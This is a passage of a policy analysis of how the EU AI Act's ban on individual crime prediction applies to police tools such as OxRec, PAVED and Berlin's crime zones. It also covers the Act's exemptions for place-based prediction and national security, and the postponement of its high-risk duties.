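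Their opinion is not a court ruling, and Dutch scholars have questioned whether the Act covers OxRec at all. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree that if OxRec is an AI system, it would be prohibited without human involvement. The probation service denied that it was one because it does not keep learning while in use, but this is a bad argument because the Act does not require that of an AI system. A better argument for the probation service's position is that OxRec relies on a statistical method from the 1970s, in which people choose the variables and the computer only calculates the weight of each. The inspectors thought that learning the weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners was enough to make it AI. Bijlsma and colleagues find this persuasive at first sight but note that some disciplines class similar methods as machine learning and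 others as ordinary statistics.

Three other Dutch tools predict reoffending by men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors decided that these tools were not AI because people had devised their scoring rules. Article 5 therefore does not apply to them, although officers' conclusions matched the tools' results in 82% of cases, even more often than they matched OxRec's. Ferris and Lyall write that most of the automated systems in European policing and criminal justice use classic statistical methods. If the courts decide that such methods are not AI, police could use them to score people on nationality and address alone without breaking the AI Act's ban.

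## Place-based prediction and national security, which the ban leaves out

Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions about a person. Police can therefore forecast burglaries street by street, even with software that uses residents' nationality and income. The AI Act also does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for national security, so a government may use them to score named individuals. Fair Trials and Ferris criticised both gaps in December 2023.

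### When a map becomes a profile

The European Commission reasons in paragraph 212 of its guidelines that place-based prediction does not, in principle, assess a specific individual. Its main example is software that uses past crime rates and street maps to score parts of a city for burglary or knife crime, which helps police decide where to send patrols. Sensors that locate gunshots, another of its examples, do not predict anything, because someone has already fired the gun.

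A place-based system can fall under the ban if a location's score becomes part of a person's profile (paragraph 213). Software that rates a man as a likely burglar because he lives in a high-crime area is person-based, so police may use it only if it falls outside the ban for another reason, such as the human-assessment exclusion.

This test depends on what the software does, not on what officers do with the result. If a program combines a street's score with a driver's details to produce a risk rating, it has assessed the driver. If an officer sees a young man in a red zone on the map and stops him, the officer has linked him to the zone's risk and no AI system has assessed anyone, though the young man may not notice the difference.

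Ferris objects mostly to the exclusion of place-based systems. Ferris and Lyall accept that these systems contain no data on specific individuals, but argue that the forecasts give police a reason to stop people in poor and racialised neighbourhoods. The EU's Court could still disagree with the Commission and bring such systems within the ban, but the wording gives it little support, because the article refers to risk assessments "of natural persons", not of districts.

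### Whether Parliament's text covered crime maps

Ferris and Lyall call the final ban "substantially weaker" than the version Parliament adopted in June 2023. This is true for predictions about people, but it is less clear that Parliament's version would have banned crime maps.

Parliament's text arguably covered place-based prediction. It applied to predicting that an offence would occur, which need not involve a named offender, as well as to assessing a person's risk of offending. It also listed location and the past criminal behaviour of groups among the forbidden grounds for a prediction, and a map of likely burglaries relies on where past burglaries happened.

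On a narrower reading, the opening words, "natural persons or groups thereof", limit everything that follows to risk assessments of people. The phrase "the person's location" also implies a person to locate. The residents of a district might count as a group, but a burglary map does not assess them, since the burglars may live somewhere else.

The narrower reading fits the wording better. Ferris had asked Parliament in 2022 to extend the ban to systems that target areas, but MEPs responded with words about groups and a person's location and did not mention areas. The governments therefore probably removed wording that a court might have stretched to cover some crime maps, especially those that use data about residents, rather than a clear ban on such maps.

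### What the Statewatch research found

The evidence for Ferris's objection comes from research done in 2023 and 2024 by AlgoRace in Spain, AlgorithmWatch in Germany, La Quadrature du Net in France and Technopolice in Belgium. The researchers interviewed developers, police officials and people affected by the systems. They also made freedom of information requests and studied contracts, internal evaluations and academic papers. Authorities rejected or ignored many of the requests, often citing commercial secrecy or national security.

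Ferris and Lyall, who compiled the results, say the project chose these countries partly because police there were already known to use predictive systems widely, so the findings are a poor guide to how common such systems are elsewhere in Europe.

The researchers identified at least nine "hotspot" systems, which use records of past crimes to forecast where the next ones will happen. Seven Spanish regions use one from the company EuroCop. The number of German states using such systems fell from six in 2018 to three, and France's Gendarmerie abandoned both of the systems the researchers found there, PAVED and PredVol. The report's claim that European police are "increasingly" adopting predictive technology may be right overall, but its evidence shows that the use of hotspot systems has fallen in Germany and France.

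PAVED forecast burglaries and car thefts using 15 social and demographic variables, including nationality, immigration, household income and education. PredVol's developer told La Quadrature du Net that the system used 600 such variables. In Spain, the National Police's P3-DSS divided Madrid's residents by nationality and calculated a "police contact goal" for each group, the amount of patrol time it should receive.

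Ferris and Lyall treat these nationality groups as stand-ins for race. But they also write that the goal depended on a group's size relative to the area, which would be an odd way to target groups for their supposed criminality. The designers may have wanted to spread patrols evenly, but residents' nationality still influenced where the police went.

Removing nationality from the data may not change much. Risk Terrain Modelling, which police use in Paris and in Zennevallei in Belgium, scores places by features such as bars, bus stops and street lighting. Amnesty International UK examined the London police's use of the same method and found that areas with high predicted violence corresponded significantly with those where more deprived Black and Asian people lived. The Dutch police dropped a count of "non-Western" residents from their Crime Anticipation System but kept data on income and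 benefits.

A forecast matters more where the police also have extra powers. Berlin's police designate some places as *kriminalitätsbelastete Orte*, or "places affected by crime", based on crime statistics and other information they have not specified. In these zones they may check people's identity and search them without concrete suspicion. The police say this deters crime and makes people feel safer. Wrangelkiez United, a residents' group in one of the zones, says the checks almost exclusively affect Black people and other minorities, including students on their way to a language school.

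This is good evidence about what goes into the systems and what police may do in the places they mark, but it does not measure the software's effect on policing. The report cites a finding by France's human rights ombudsman that police are 20 times more likely to stop young men perceived as Black or Arab than other people, but that figure covers the whole country, including areas where police don't use crime maps. To isolate the effect of a forecast, researchers would have to compare stops in similar areas where police did and did not use one. This would be hard even to begin in Belgium, where police have historically not had to record their stops.

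The report contains equally little about whether the maps reduce crime. A source told La Quadrature du Net that there was no conclusive evidence that Risk Terrain Modelling had reduced crime in France.

### PAVED under the legal test

PAVED is a useful test of the ban because it used sensitive information about residents without scoring any of them. It would probably count as an AI system, since it relied on machine learning, and the Gendarmerie clearly used it. But it forecast where burglaries and car thefts would happen, not the risk that a particular person would commit one. It therefore does not meet the second condition of Article 5(1)(d), and the ban would not apply if the Gendarmerie brought it back.

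Place-based prediction falls outside the ban even when it uses data on nationality. The share of foreign residents in a district describes the district, so using it does not profile any individual resident.

If the Gendarmerie connected PAVED to number-plate cameras, and the software gave car owners a higher burglary score for living in a red zone, it would be profiling the owners. The ban would apply if the score relied only on their addresses and the map, but the police could keep using the map by itself.

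Police reportedly used PAVED in a way that falls between these two cases. A source told La Quadrature du Net that police used its hotspots to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity and vehicle checks in those places. Anyone passing through could then be checked because of a forecast, even though PAVED had not assessed that person.

Other laws may help, but less than Ferris and Lyall suggest. They write that nationality, immigration status and gender are, or may count as, "special categories" of data, which get extra legal protection. The EU definition that Statewatch quotes in *Automating Authority* includes racial or ethnic origin but not nationality or gender, so they would have to argue that nationality reveals ethnicity. The rule they cite against discriminatory profiling also protects "natural persons", which again raises the problem that a map does not profile individuals. Laws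 on police stops look more promising. Germany's constitution, for instance, forbids police to check people because of their race, even on a street that a map marks as high-risk.

### The national security exemption

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who uses it. An intelligence service could hire a private company to score individuals, and the company would be exempt too. Statewatch points out that police who used a system solely for national security would also be exempt.

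France's representative in the Council told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence from the AI Act "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore and colleagues. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A source in Parliament told the journalists, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

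Critics fear that police will invoke national security to avoid the Act. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police with "national security concerns" could freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. Statewatch repeats the warning but adds that the practicalities "may be more complicated".

The fear is most plausible for terrorism, which is both a national security matter and a crime that the police investigate. According to the EU's Court, national security includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, "such as terrorist activities". A government might therefore try to keep a prohibited tool, like the one in the Commission's terrorism example, by calling it a national security system.

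In its guidelines, the European Commission says that AI used for ordinary police tasks, including preventing threats to public security, always falls under the Act. It adds that national security does not cover road safety or the administration of justice. The Future of Privacy Forum complains that the guidelines do not clarify where law enforcement ends and national security begins. This is a little unfair given those rules, but the complaint is justified for terrorism, because the same investigation can serve both purposes.

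The word "exclusively" offers firmer protection because, under Recital 24, a system a company markets for both law enforcement and national security must comply with the Act. If police borrow a security service's system for their own work, even temporarily, the Act covers that use. A company therefore could not sell the terrorism tool to police just because an intelligence agency had bought it too. The agency could still use it for national security, and the Act's registration duties would not apply to a system it kept solely for that purpose.

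The Court may also limit the exemption. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that it conflicts with judgments from 2020 and 2022, which kept private companies under EU law even when they did national security work. She said governments have to justify relying on national security, and the Court reads the exception very restrictively. But those cases concerned telecommunications companies that retained customer data, whereas the AI Act exempts national security work "regardless of the type of entity" doing it. The judgments therefore make a broad exemption vulnerable to challenge, but they don't settle what the AI Act's exemption means.

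Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exceptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. He is right that an exemption from the AI Act does not make a system lawful. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel doubts that these protections will help many people. She told the same journalists that oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Secrecy would make complaining even harder, since people can hardly challenge a score they do not know they have.

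Ireland's government has opted out of some of the Act's rules on policing, including the ban on individual risk assessments, according to Statewatch. Irish police still have to follow EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### The duties on systems that remain legal

The Future of Privacy Forum writes that a system which does not meet all the conditions of the ban "will be classified as a high-risk AI system". This is broadly right for person-based police tools, but for crime maps it conflicts with the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

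Point 6 of the Act's Annex III lists the high-risk uses of AI in law enforcement, including assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime (6(a)) or of offending (6(d)), and profiling people in criminal investigations (6(e)). The European Commission's draft guidance places systems that predict the place and time of crimes outside all three categories if they do not profile individuals. The guidance is not final, but it follows the wording of the list, which, like the ban, refers to natural persons.

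On the Commission's reading, crime-mapping systems like PAVED would be neither prohibited nor high-risk, although the governments had argued for the duties for high-risk systems as the alternative to a ban.

Person-based tools that escape the ban face stricter rules. Statewatch criticises a provision that lets companies decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. Makers of person-based tools should not be able to use this provision, because the European Commission says it does not apply to systems that profile people.

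The high-risk duties, however, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The change took effect on 27 July and covers law enforcement, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to supervise and assess AI systems.

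Police may have even longer to comply with the high-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the duties apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys a permitted person-based tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

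The Omnibus also shows that legislators can add to the list of prohibited practices. They used it to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but they did not add crime maps.

Even when the duties apply, the public will learn little from them. Makers and users of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, but systems used by police and migration authorities go into a section the public cannot see. Police are also exempt from several duties to tell people about AI and explain its role in decisions. Ferris and Lyall conclude that the Act contains "effectively no transparency measures" for predictive policing. For the public, that is close to true, although supervisors should receive some information and, as Statewatch notes, data protection law may still give individuals a right to an explanation.

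National data protection authorities supervise police AI. Statewatch describes them as underfunded, and they do not have to offer a remedy to people who complain. A crime map may not be listed even in the non-public register, so journalists and campaigners will still depend on information requests, which police often refused in the Statewatch research.

### The call for national and local bans

Ferris has continued to campaign since the Act became law. "These systems must be banned," he said when Statewatch published the report in June 2025. He and Lyall now want national parliaments to ban predictive systems, and city and local councils to do the same where they have the power.

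Until then, Ferris and Lyall want safeguards, including rigorous testing of each system before police use it and a public register describing its data and methods. Police would also have to tell people when a prediction had contributed to action against them and explain how to challenge it. These measures would fill some of the gaps in the Act, and they would be useful even to someone who rejects a ban. For example, the public register would make it easier to find out which police forces use crime maps.

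At one point the report goes much further and supports a prohibition on "all uses of AI and algorithms" in law enforcement and criminal justice. Taken literally, this would include software that schedules patrol shifts. The report's evidence covers prediction, profiling, video surveillance and police databases, and does not support a ban that broad.

National laws could nevertheless go further than the AI Act by covering predictions about places as well as people, and simple statistical tools as well as AI. The European Commission accepts that national police law may further restrict individual crime prediction where the EU ban does not apply. In Berlin, however, a ban on prediction software might change little, because the police could still designate zones by other means and check people there without concrete suspicion. To stop that, the city's legislators would have to change police powers.
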